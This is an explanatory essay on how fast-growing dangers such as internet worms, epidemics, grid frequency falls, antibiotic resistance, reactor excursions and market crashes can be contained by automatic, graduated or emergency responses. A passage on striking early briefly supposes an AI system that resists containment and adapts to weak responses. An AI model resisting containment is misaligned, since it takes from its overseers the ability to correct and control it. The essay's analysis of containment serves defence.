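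If every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting worked with any reaction time under 20 minutes. This is because, with about 4.3 billion possible addresses, an infected machine that tries ten a second hits a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. If the defence blocks each machine sooner than that, the average machine infects fewer than one other and the outbreak dies out. With a longer delay, the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine. Blocking machines after a delay R gives a removal rate of u = 1/R, so stopping the outbreak requires u to exceed r.

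Content filtering could be delayed by almost two hours and still work, because a single update stops every copy of the worm and only has to arrive before the worm has reached 1% of its targets. For a worm that starts from one machine and grows at the average rate, the formula for the time available gives about 2.7 hours. The simulated deadline is shorter partly because it also had to cover outbreaks in which the worm, by chance, spread faster than average early on.

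These deadlines are somewhat too strict for Code Red itself. The simulated settings imply that infections doubled about every 14 minutes. In the real outbreak they doubled every 37 minutes, so blacklisting could have taken about 53 minutes to react. For faster worms, the deadlines are far too lenient. At 100 probes per second, keeping infections to 10% required blacklisting to react within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes per second, content filtering had about 2 minutes. Slammer's doubling time implies that each infected machine found a new victim about every 12 seconds and that the worm had infected 1% of its targets after about 80 seconds.

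A worm that carried a list of its targets would spread even faster, because it would not have to search for them. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver, 2004), whose abstract Granneman quotes in *The math behind Flash Worms*, describes a simulation of Slammer with such a list. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Hardly any response that involves detecting a worm, agreeing that it is dangerous and blocking it could be completed in that time.

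A fast response can still fail if too much traffic bypasses the filters. Moore and colleagues tested content filtering with a two-hour reaction time on a map of the real internet. With filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks, the worm still infected more than a quarter of its targets. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carry most of the traffic between other networks.

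Even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm that sent 100 probes per second, however fast they reacted. Their filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Filtering does not clean infected machines, so it can only slow growth, and the worm could still spread through the remaining 1.1% of paths. If those paths were evenly distributed, the worm's doubling time would lengthen from under a minute and a half to about two hours, which still allows 11 doublings in a day.

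Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths, which they considered very hard to build. They also assumed that the worm's code stays the same, which favours the defenders. If each copy looked different, content filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

### Large, leverage and cascading risks

The formula for the time available assumes steady doubling from a small start, but many disasters do not grow that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify catastrophes by how much damage has occurred when people can first respond and how much a single later step can add.

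For a large risk, such as an asteroid strike, N₀ exceeds C, so the time available is negative whatever the doubling time. Only prevention, resilience and preparations made before the event can help.

Leverage risks, such as nuclear war, escalate in one or a few steps, most often in systems that people built to concentrate power or control. This leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step can prevent most of the harm. Defenders should therefore identify these steps in advance and focus on them.

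Responses have the most to offer against cascading risks. For these, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early, responding faster, and making sure that the process cannot disable the response. A plan for a power cut, for example, should not exist only on computers. They add that a cascade can still be hard to stop if it undermines cooperation, stays hidden like a disease with a long incubation period, or moves too fast.

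Whether a process is too fast to contain depends on how quickly the responder can act. Slammer was effectively a large risk for human administrators, who needed about an hour to respond, because the spread was over before they could do anything. It would have been a cascading risk for a filter that reacted within seconds.

It can also be hard to tell a cascade from a single large step. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis by Johnson and others that attributed ultrafast share price movements to trading algorithms. Braun and others found in 2018 that a single large order dominated most of these miniature crashes. If that is right, checking large orders would prevent more of them than slowing the feedback between algorithms. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the same question open for an AI system that rapidly improves itself. This could be a leverage risk if one algorithmic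 advance was enough, or a fast cascade if it took many.

### What must be automatic and what can wait for people

The time a process takes to grow a hundredfold, 6.64 doubling times, gives a rough idea of who or what can respond:

| Process | Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor with k raised by 0.0005, if all neutrons were prompt | 1.4 seconds | 9 seconds | None that is dependable; the design has to prevent it |
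| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 56 seconds | Automatic filtering |
| The same reactor with delayed neutrons | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | Automatic regulation under human supervision |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 4 hours | Automatic filtering, or staff on duty with a prepared plan |
| Epidemic that doubles every three days | 3 days | 20 days | People, if they notice early |

The drawback of automation is that somebody has to define the danger in advance, and the system will act on that definition even when it is wrong. Slammer was an easy case because few important services used its port, so almost everything the filters blocked was the worm. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had attacked a port that ordinary web traffic uses, filtering could have done more harm than the worm. When a process leaves days to respond, people can use some of that time to check whether the alarm is real.

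People can also decide how to respond before the event, so that they only have to carry out the plan when it happens. In the earlier example of daily doubling, the response needed ten days but had only 6.6. If six of those ten days were spent deliberating, a response agreed beforehand would take only four, leaving about two and a half days to notice the process.

Slowing the process can do as much as speeding up the response. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal by Williamson to limit how often each computer may contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate traffic. At a tenth of its speed, the Slammer worm would have taken about 13 minutes instead of 80 seconds to infect 1% of its targets. Administrators who need an hour would still be too slow, but an automatic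 filter would have time to confirm a worm before blocking anything.

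## Graduated responses: how they work and where they fail

A graduated response works as a loop, which engineers call feedback control. A person or a machine measures the process, compares the measurement with a threshold, acts, waits for the action to have an effect, then measures again and strengthens or relaxes the response. Its main advantage is that people can contain a process without knowing beforehand how strong their measures are. The control engineer Francesco Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, cites an early estimate that lockdowns cut transmission by about 50%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 80%. A government that uncertain about its measures has to try one, look at the result and adjust.

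### Proportional steps, staged steps and hysteresis

In proportional control, the strength of the response, u, follows the size of the problem:

u = k(x − x₀)

Here x is the measured value, x₀ is the target, and k, the gain, is how much the response changes for each unit of deviation. For example, the float valve in a water tank opens wider the further the water falls below the mark.

Public authorities can rarely adjust so smoothly, because people need rules they can remember and businesses need time to prepare. Instead, authorities usually set a series of thresholds, each of which triggers a fixed package of measures.

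A graduated response can switch on and off too often near its threshold. Suppose an epidemic doubles every three days without restrictions and halves every three days with them. If a government imposes restrictions at 1,600 cases and lifts them as soon as cases are lower, the count alternates between 1,600 and 800 and the rules change every three days. Engineers call this flapping. The remedy is hysteresis, which means switching a measure off at a lower level than the one that switches it on. If the government waits until cases have fallen to 400, the rules change every six days, but cases swing more widely and each period of restriction lasts longer.

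### What a late measurement does

The same rule behaves much worse if the figures are six days old, which in this example is two doubling times. Starting from 400 cases on day 0, the epidemic develops as follows:

| Day | Actual cases | Reported cases | Restrictions from this day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,600 | 400 | Off |
| 9 | 3,200 | 800 | Off |
| 12 | 6,400 | 1,600 | On |
| 15 | 3,200 | 3,200 | On |
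| 18 | 1,600 | 6,400 | On |
| 24 | 400 | 1,600 | On |
| 30 | 100 | 400 | Off |

With current figures, cases would have stayed between 400 and 1,600. With delayed figures, they swing between 100 and 6,400, because cases double twice more before officials can see that they have crossed the threshold. On day 18 officials see the highest figure of the outbreak, although actual cases have already fallen by three quarters. They may well tighten the rules when they could start planning to relax them.

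Proportional control doesn't avoid this. If x now stands for the deviation from the target, a process that grows at rate r under a response with gain k and delay τ follows

dx/dt = r x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Like any removal rate, the gain k must exceed the growth rate r, but a large gain applied to old figures overcorrects, and each overcorrection causes the next. The range of gains that work narrows as the delay τ increases, and once τ reaches 1/r, or 1.44 doubling times, no gain makes this rule stable.

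In March 2020, European governments learned of new infections too late to control a fast-growing epidemic by adjusting their measures in response to case reports. Casella fitted a simple model to outbreaks in four countries. After the first slowdown in Italy, cases doubled every 5.2 days, while reports lagged infections by 9 days. The doubling time and lag were 5.8 and 10 days in the UK, and 5.3 and 12 days in France. To allow for uncertainty about the strength of the measures, Casella concluded that the total delay had to be less than about a quarter of the doubling time, which for Italy was little more than a day. With the actual delays, a government could hold the epidemic on a planned course only if each case infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would have raised that limit to 1.2.

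The risk of correcting too late is a strong argument against what epidemiologists called mitigation, in which a government lets a virus spread at a rate hospitals can manage, because errors grow with the epidemic while the government waits. It is a much weaker argument against suppression, in which the government applies measures strong enough to make cases fall and adjusts them afterwards, since delay does not compound an error once the epidemic is shrinking.

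Casella acknowledges that no theorem extends the limit to every possible method of control, and other models are more favourable to feedback. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) analyses a policy that adjusts restrictions on movement to hold infections at a chosen rate, and finds it stable as long as the delay is less than π/2 (about 1.57) times the average infectious period. This condition covers only stability near a steady level, without Casella's margin. The simulations in *Covid-19 and Flattening the Curve* (2020) showed that even simple feedback made a precomputed policy more robust when the measurements were poor. These results are compatible with Casella's because correcting a plan with late figures is better than not correcting it, but can't make a fast epidemic safe to control.

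Delay also means the threshold should be lower. Reported active cases keep rising after a lockdown because of infections that have already happened, and because patients stay ill for weeks. Casella calculated that active cases peaked at 8 times their level at the moment of lockdown in Italy, and at 10 times in France. If 4% of active cases need intensive care, a country with 5,000 intensive care beds will fill them at 125,000 active cases. If cases rise by a factor of 8 after lockdown, the country has to act before they reach 15,625, when only 625 beds are in use. Casella warned that politicians without mathematical training might be caught by surprise.

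### Falling frequency on a power grid

Electricity grids have none of these delays, and their graduated defences can work well. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current per second. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too low, to about 47.5 Hz in continental Europe, power stations disconnect to avoid damage. Each disconnection makes the shortage worse, so the process can run away.

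Proportional reserves act first. The continental grid keeps 3,000 megawatts (MW) in reserve that responds automatically within seconds. Its output rises as the frequency falls below 50 Hz and reaches the full 3,000 MW at 49.8 Hz, so each drop of 0.1 Hz adds 1,500 MW. If a 1,500 MW power station fails, the frequency therefore settles near 49.9 Hz. This reserve can't bring it back to 50 Hz, because it runs only while there is a deviation. Slower reserves take over during the next few minutes, restore the frequency to 50 Hz and free the fast ones for the next failure.

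If the reserves are not enough, the grid sheds load, which means disconnecting customers in steps. Storage units that are charging have to start supplying power or disconnect before any customer loses supply. The European Commission's *network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016), then a draft, set the first compulsory step for each grid:

| Grid | Frequency at the first step | Share of total load disconnected |
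|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 49 Hz | 5% |
| Ireland | 48.85 Hz | 6% |
| Great Britain | 48.8 Hz | 5% |
| Nordic countries | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 5% |

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) made these values law. On the continent, further steps follow down to 48 Hz, where the total load disconnected must reach about 45%. The scheme must have at least six steps, none larger than 10%. If generation falls short by 12%, a first step of 5% and a second of 8% stop the decline, and most customers never notice. One large step would be simpler, but it would black out far more people than necessary in most failures. It could also push the frequency too high, which makes generators disconnect as well.

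In a severe disturbance the frequency may fall by half a hertz per second, crossing the whole range from 49 to 48 Hz in two seconds. The relays that disconnect customers therefore measure the frequency locally and act without waiting for approval. They can do this because frequency, unlike any measurement of an epidemic, is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, is available at once, and shows directly whether generation matches demand.

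Great Britain's grid used its first step of automatic disconnection on 9 August 2019. According to the system operator, National Grid ESO, the grid lost a large offshore wind farm and part of a gas power station after a lightning strike. Reserves stopped the fall in frequency at about 49.1 Hz. Then another turbine at the gas station shut down, the frequency reached 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The frequency was back to normal within minutes, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes. Operators reconnected customers only after the grid had recovered, a form of hysteresis, because reconnecting them at 48.9 Hz would have immediately caused the shortage again.

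Load shedding corrects a shortage of power and little else. It operated as designed in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which began with excessive voltage, but did not prevent the collapse.

### The UK's restrictions in 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined a graduated response that relied on far worse measurements. On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to isolate if ill and to avoid unnecessary contact. A week later it ordered them to stay at home. In the *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, Hallett judged the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month.

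Hallett wants governments to avoid lockdowns if at all possible. She accepts that by 23 March the governments had no alternative to one, but concludes that their earlier inaction had put them in that position. If they had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. At the very least, they would have had time to find out whether the restrictions were working.

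Casella's figures support this last point. The effect of the 16 March advice appeared in reported cases about ten days later, around 26 March, three days after the prime minister had announced the lockdown. The government followed the first steps of the loop but had to escalate without waiting to see whether the advice had worked.

They give less support to the idea that the lockdown could have been avoided altogether. Casella estimated that the advice lengthened the doubling time from 3.4 to 5.8 days and left each case infecting 2.3 others. Measures of that strength would have slowed the epidemic whenever they began, but would not have stopped it. In a 2021 paper, however, the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and found that fatal infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began. If Wood is right, earlier advice might have been enough. The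 two analyses differ on how much people had changed their behaviour by 23 March. Testing was very limited at the time, so daily case reports are weak evidence for settling this, and Hallett's "conceivably" seems about right.

The report's most quoted number comes from its executive summary, which said modelling had "established" that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. A team at Imperial College London whose earlier work had helped to justify the lockdown produced the 48% figure, and the Inquiry used it to calculate the 23,000.

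In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised this wording in a statement, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, but did not challenge the Inquiry's conclusions on timing. The regulator said that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the result was. It also objected that the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown, although Neil Ferguson of Imperial had confirmed that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier.

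The second criticism matters more for judging graduated action. An epidemic grows 4.2-fold in a week if it doubles every 3.4 days, but only 2.3-fold if it doubles every 5.8 days. The number of deaths an earlier start prevents therefore depends heavily on which measures start earlier. These growth factors are much cruder than the Imperial model, and either would imply a larger reduction than the model's 48%. The scenario also kept the lockdown, so the 23,000 figure cannot be used to judge whether milder measures could have replaced it.

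In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary agreed that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report used "estimated" and "could have". Connah maintained that the finding rested on all the evidence, with the model serving only as an illustration.

Other critics went further. The economist David Paton, writing for UnHerd (2025), accused the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, wrote that it often took premises at face value. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported their later criticism that it had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, had already argued that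 public presentations tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the measures against it. If so, each step did more harm than the people choosing it believed, which is a reason to start with smaller ones.

The autumn of 2020 is a better test, because by then the UK had good data and an explicit system of stages. From 14 October, England placed each area in one of three tiers. Tier 1 had a curfew for pubs and restaurants and a limit on the size of gatherings. Tier 2 also restricted mixing between households, and tier 3 closed many venues. Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021), in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, estimated from data on movement and social contacts how much each measure reduced R, the number of people each case infects:

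| Measure | Reduction in R | Highest R at which it stops growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 2% | 1.02 |
| Tier 3 | 10% | 1.11 |
| England's second lockdown, schools open | 22% | 1.28 |
| Lockdown as strict as that in Wales, schools open | 32% | 1.47 |

The last column follows from the middle one, since a measure that cuts R by a fraction f stops growth only if R was below 1/(1 − f). Even the top tier could stop only an epidemic that was barely growing. Infections continued to rise in every region, and a second national lockdown began on 5 November. In the model, the tiers still reduced deaths between October and March from 58,500 to 48,600, and a four-week lockdown as strict as the one in Wales, but with schools open, reduced them further, to 36,800.

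Hallett found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the November lockdown or conceivably avoided it. Davies and colleagues report that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives in the short term, but that cases would have risen again faster after January because more people would still have been susceptible. How much that faster rise matters depends partly on whether vaccines are available by then, and the UK began vaccinating in December.

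The best support for graduated action comes from Scotland. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the quick use of stringent local measures there slowed the growth in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Scottish response was graduated by area, but each step was strong. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October to tighten restrictions but didn't begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week before reimposing them, and cases rose by 25%. These places also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of speed.

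### Opponents that adapt

The loop relies on a step that works today still working next week. An opponent that learns or evolves can use the time between steps to overcome them.

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed this happening. They built a dish 120 cm long and 60 cm wide, divided it into bands of black agar with different concentrations of an antibiotic, and covered it with a soft layer that bacteria could swim through. They then released *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, at the drug-free ends. The concentrations rose towards the middle, here as multiples of the lowest dose that stops the original strain from growing:

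| Antibiotic | Concentrations from edge to centre | Time for bacteria to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim | 0, 3, 30, 300, 3,000 | 10 days |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 | 12 days |

The bacteria stopped at each boundary until a resistant mutant appeared and its descendants spread through the next band. By the time they had covered the centre, their resistance to trimethoprim had increased 10,000-fold and their resistance to ciprofloxacin 100,000-fold.

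A second experiment tested whether the intermediate steps mattered. The bacteria faced either a direct jump from no drug to a high dose or the same jump with one intermediate band in between. The high dose was 3,000 times the inhibitory level for trimethoprim and 2,000 times for ciprofloxacin. The bacteria never adapted to the direct jump. A few partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had diffused across the boundary, but they didn't advance. With an intermediate band, the bacteria spread into the high dose, though less easily if the band was too strong.

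To illustrate why, suppose that surviving the high dose takes two mutations, and that each occurs once in 100 million cell divisions. Ten billion divisions then produce about 100 cells with one of the mutations, but the chance that any cell acquires both at once is about one in a million. A moderate dose kills the other cells and lets the single mutants multiply. Once there are ten billion of them, about 100 of their offspring will have the second mutation too.

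The result holds for more than one drug. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, bacteria crossed five bands of ampicillin, each five times as strong as the last, within nine days. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* compared strains evolved against three different antibiotics and found 22 chromosomal sites involved in resistance to all three. This suggests that adaptations to one measure may help an opponent against the next.

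But Baym and colleagues did not intend the plate to model a patient. Its bands also stayed in place, so a stalled population had as long as it needed to produce the right mutant. When doses rise over time, the population has to adapt before the next increase, so steps that come faster than it can adapt may work where slow ones fail.

Human opponents, unlike bacteria, can understand a threat and decide to stop. Cold War strategists relied on this in their theory of escalation. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis conducted mostly in words to "spasm war", in which both sides fire everything they have. Six thresholds divide the ladder, including the first use of nuclear weapons. At each rung, both sides have a chance to see where they stand and settle before the next. Kahn didn't expect them to climb in order, and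 warned that they might skip rungs or misjudge which one they were on.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that two enemies who can't negotiate can still respect a limit if both recognise it. "No nuclear weapons" can serve as such a limit because using none differs in kind from using any, but "only a few nuclear weapons" can't, because nothing distinguishes a few from slightly more. A graduated response with a few clearly different stages may therefore restrain an opponent better than one with many small stages. Schelling also described how small steps favour the side that is testing a limit. In his example, a child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single move seems worth punishing.

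The usual objection to gradual escalation comes from the war in Vietnam. From March 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam in slowly increasing steps, partly to persuade its government to negotiate and partly to avoid provoking China. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted a heavy attack at the start. They argued that the gradual campaign gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies, build air defences and learn that it could endure each step, and North Vietnam did all three. Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that a heavier campaign would have failed too, because the guerrilla war in the South needed few supplies that bombing could cut off. Both arguments may be right, since gradual steps can waste time even when a faster approach would also have failed. A heavy first attack can also bring in a more dangerous opponent, and the fear of China was reasonable because Chinese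 troops had entered the Korean War in 1950.

### When to go step by step and when to strike early

Graduated action suits processes that people can measure in much less than a doubling time. At least one available step must more than cancel the growth, and England's tiers failed this condition even where officials applied them promptly. Graduated action is more useful when the measures are easy to reverse and their side effects are poorly known, because each small step is then also a low-risk experiment. It is also suited to dealing with opponents who would rather stop than continue, provided they can tell what the next step will be.

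A strong early blow is better when the loop is slow compared with the growth. The extra cost of waiting can be much longer than the wait itself. If a process doubles every T days unchecked and halves every h days under an emergency measure, a delay of w days adds

w × h / T

days to the time the measure has to stay in force. For an epidemic that doubles every 3.4 days and halves every two weeks under lockdown, waiting one week adds about 29 days of lockdown. People who dislike lockdowns thus have a reason to want an unavoidable one early. The calculation assumes that it really is unavoidable, and during that week nobody may know.

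A bacterium, an army or an AI system that resists containment can adapt to a weak response, which is another reason to strike hard. But the strike has to be more than the opponent can survive. The bacteria failed at the direct jump because the dose was 2,000 or 3,000 times what normally stops them. A dose that looked drastic but left some of them growing would have let them adapt, as the intermediate band did. Anyone unsure whether a measure would be decisive may do better to hold it in reserve and slow the process in ways that give the opponent little to adapt to, such as cutting off its supplies.

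## Emergency responses: how a shutdown is designed to work

Finding the right strength for a graduated response takes time. An emergency response goes straight to full strength at a set limit, so nobody has to work out how fast the process is growing or how much force would be enough. Its designers accept that the system will be unusable for a while. A reactor that scrams stops generating electricity, and nobody can sell shares on an exchange that has halted trading.

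The response also has to work separately from the normal controls, because a fault in those controls may be what let the process run away. This is difficult because both systems often need the same measurements. In many reactors designed by Westinghouse, the control system takes some of its readings from the protection system's sensors. According to the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, these readings go through amplifiers that pass signals in only one direction, so a short circuit on the control side cannot affect the protection side. A bad sensor could still mislead the controls and disable one protection channel at the same time, so the protection system has to withstand a second, independent failure as well.

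### From the sensor to the falling rods

If the pressure in such a reactor's cooling system rises too high, the scram proceeds as follows:

1. Four sensors measure the pressure, each with its own wiring and power supply.
2. An electronic switch compares each reading with a fixed limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 164 bar. Below the limit, the switch lets a current flow. At the limit, it turns the current off.
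3. These currents hold contacts closed in two separate sets of logic circuits, called trains. If at least two of the four currents stop, the contacts open and break the circuit in each train.
4. Each train has been supplying current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed. The coil loses its current and the breaker opens.
5. The two breakers sit one behind the other on the line that powers the control rod drives. When either one opens, every drive loses power and all the rods fall into the core.

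The trigger is simple, but the equipment is complex. An older version of the system, for a plant with four cooling loops, contains about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts.

The rods stop the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing decay heat. By a common approximation, a reactor that has run for a year still produces about 6% of its full power one second after a scram, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor with a full heat output of 3,000 MW, that is still about 15 MW after a day. This is why the IAEA lists controlling the power and cooling the fuel as separate safety functions.

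In an accident, the protection system also starts the emergency cooling. Its logic circuits send a current to relays, which start pumps and move valves. Unlike a scram, which happens when the power fails, this cooling needs power. At Fukushima Daiichi, the scram worked but the emergency cooling did not. US rules also require Westinghouse plants to have a circuit, described in the NRC's *Issue 115*, that is independent of the trip system and that stops the turbine and starts a backup water supply even if the scram fails.

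### Fail-safe design

A fail-safe device goes into its safe state when it breaks in the most likely way. For a reactor's protection system, the NRC considers loss of input power the most likely failure. The rods stay up only while current flows, so a cut wire or a dead power supply causes a scram instead of preventing one. This design also causes an occasional scram when the reactor doesn't need one.

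Designers have to decide which state is safe, and that can depend on the accident. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, for example, the inner valves were fail-safe for containing radioactive material but not for cooling the fuel.

A fail-safe circuit also cannot help if a part sticks. On 22 February 1983, the protection system at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The same thing happened three days later. Operators shut down the reactor by hand both times. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes both failures to improper maintenance, which had let the devices that release the breakers wear out.

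The NRC then required plants of this type to connect the automatic signal to a second coil in each breaker, which opens the breaker when it receives a current. Either coil can open the breaker, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, so it now opens if one current stops or if another starts. Few faults would prevent both from working.

### How many sensors should agree

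A sensor can miss a real danger, or it can signal one that does not exist and cause an unnecessary shutdown, called a spurious trip. Extra sensors reduce one problem or both, depending on how many must signal danger before the system shuts down.

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger. Suppose it also has a 1% chance each month of giving a false alarm, which lasts until technicians check the sensors at the end of the month. If the sensors fail independently and p is the chance of failure, a one-out-of-two system misses a danger only when both sensors do, with probability p², but trips spuriously when either gives a false alarm, with probability 2p − p². In a two-out-of-two system these probabilities are the other way round. A two-out-of-three system goes wrong, in either direction, only when at least two sensors do:

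3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

| Sensors that must agree | Missed trips per 10,000 real dangers | Spurious trips in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 100 | 1.2 |
| One out of two | 1 | 2.4 |
| Two out of two | 199 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 0.04 |
| Two out of four | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding a second sensor reduces either missed dangers or spurious trips but increases the other. A two-out-of-three system has far fewer of both than a single sensor. It misses three times as many dangers as a one-out-of-two system but has about 67 times fewer spurious trips.

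Two-out-of-three voting is also easier to test. Technicians can put one of the three sensors into its tripped state without scramming the reactor, and the other two then work as a one-out-of-two system. Some of the neutron detectors in Westinghouse plants use one-out-of-two voting, so technicians have to bypass a detector before testing it, which leaves only one in service.

The table is too optimistic because real sensors share causes of failure, such as a technician who calibrates all of them wrongly. If 5% of the dangers each sensor misses have a cause that affects all the sensors, a two-out-of-three system misses about 8 dangers in 10,000 instead of 3, and adding more sensors cannot bring the figure below 5.

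### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers measure the reliability of an emergency system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands per year gives the expected number of failed responses per year.

Testing matters so much because a system on standby can break without anyone noticing. If a part breaks at a rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of length L, repairing it whenever they find it broken, a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. As long as λL is small, the probability of failure on demand is therefore about

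λL / 2

A part that breaks once in 50 years on average has a failure rate, λ, of 0.02 per year. With a yearly test, its probability of failure on demand is 1%, and with a monthly test it is less than 0.1%. If nobody tests it for 20 years, the chance that it no longer works is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. A part in constant use rarely has this problem, because people notice when it stops working.

A spurious trip can serve as a test. The NRC (1991) described a plant where a false signal caused a scram and all the rods went in. About 22 seconds later, operators discovered that one of the two breakers was still closed. The circuit card that should have released it had failed, but opening the other breaker had been enough to insert the rods. Without the false signal, the fault might have stayed hidden until the next test.

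Technicians test a running reactor's protection system in overlapping parts. The newer version of the system checks its logic with electrical pulses too short to move the breakers. To test a breaker itself, technicians first close a bypass breaker beside it, which keeps the rods powered. Closing both bypass breakers at once makes them trip open. A full test of the emergency cooling equipment requires a shutdown. Plants generally test one of the two trains every 18 months, alternating between them, so each gets a full test about every three years.

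Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimates that a common version of the system has a 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ probability of failing on demand, or about 1 in 45,000, with an uncertainty range from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 18,000. The estimate comes from a model of the whole system, using failure rates from a review of about 15,000 events at US plants from 1984 to 1995. Common-cause failures made up about 95% of this probability. The largest contributor was a simultaneous failure of the two cards that release the breakers. In 1989, maintenance work had disabled both cards at one plant, which was shut down at the time.

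If an operator can also scram the reactor by hand, the estimate falls to about 1 in 180,000, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards. The breakers contributed less than 10% of the estimate without manual scrams, although most earlier studies had expected them to be the weakest part. The laboratory credits the second coil and better maintenance for the improvement since the early 1980s. The estimate comes from a model because 12 years of operation included far too few failed scrams to measure such a small probability directly.

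### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

A reliable emergency measure can still act too late. On 19 December 2007, a chemical reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

The first step of the process used molten sodium and gave off heat. Operators warmed the mixture, turned off the heating at about 149 °C and started the cooling at about 182 °C. On the day of the explosion, the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The Board could not identify which part had failed, but the cooling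 system had no backup and several single faults could have disabled it.

The Board had a laboratory repeat the recipe in a sealed container. The intended reaction began to give off heat at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium and the solvent began a second, much stronger reaction. It raised the temperature by about 1,300 °C per minute and the pressure by about 32,000 psi per minute.

T2's emergency measure was a rupture disk, a plate that bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents escape through a pipe. According to employees, it was set to burst at 400 psi. At the rate in the laboratory test, the pressure would rise from 400 psi to 600 psi, the reactor's maximum working pressure, in less than half a second. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases New Safety Video Runaway Explosion at T2 Laboratories* reports that the disk burst, but too late to save the reactor. The Board found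 that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device set at 400 psi would probably have failed, whatever its size.

The same disk set at 75 psi would probably have prevented the explosion. It would have burst during the first reaction, and the mixture would have boiled off through the pipe, carrying away heat and unreacted chemicals before the second reaction could start. The disk had to burst before the mixture reached 199 °C, only 17 degrees above the temperature at which operators normally started the cooling. But operators normally held the pressure at 50 psi, so with a 75 psi setting, smaller disturbances would also have burst the disk and ruined a batch.

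The owners probably did not know about this deadline. One of them had developed the process in a one-litre glass reactor and never heated it above 193 °C. The other chose the disk to handle the hydrogen from normal production. Three of the first ten full-size batches had heated up unexpectedly, but T2 changed the recipe each time and continued. The operating procedures no longer covered a loss of cooling, though an earlier version had told operators to open the water supply fully. With no plan, the operator spent part of the last ten minutes waiting for someone who might know what to do.

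### Trading halts

A market-wide trading halt is an emergency response that its designers built to end quickly. US exchanges introduced these halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, they depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
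| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

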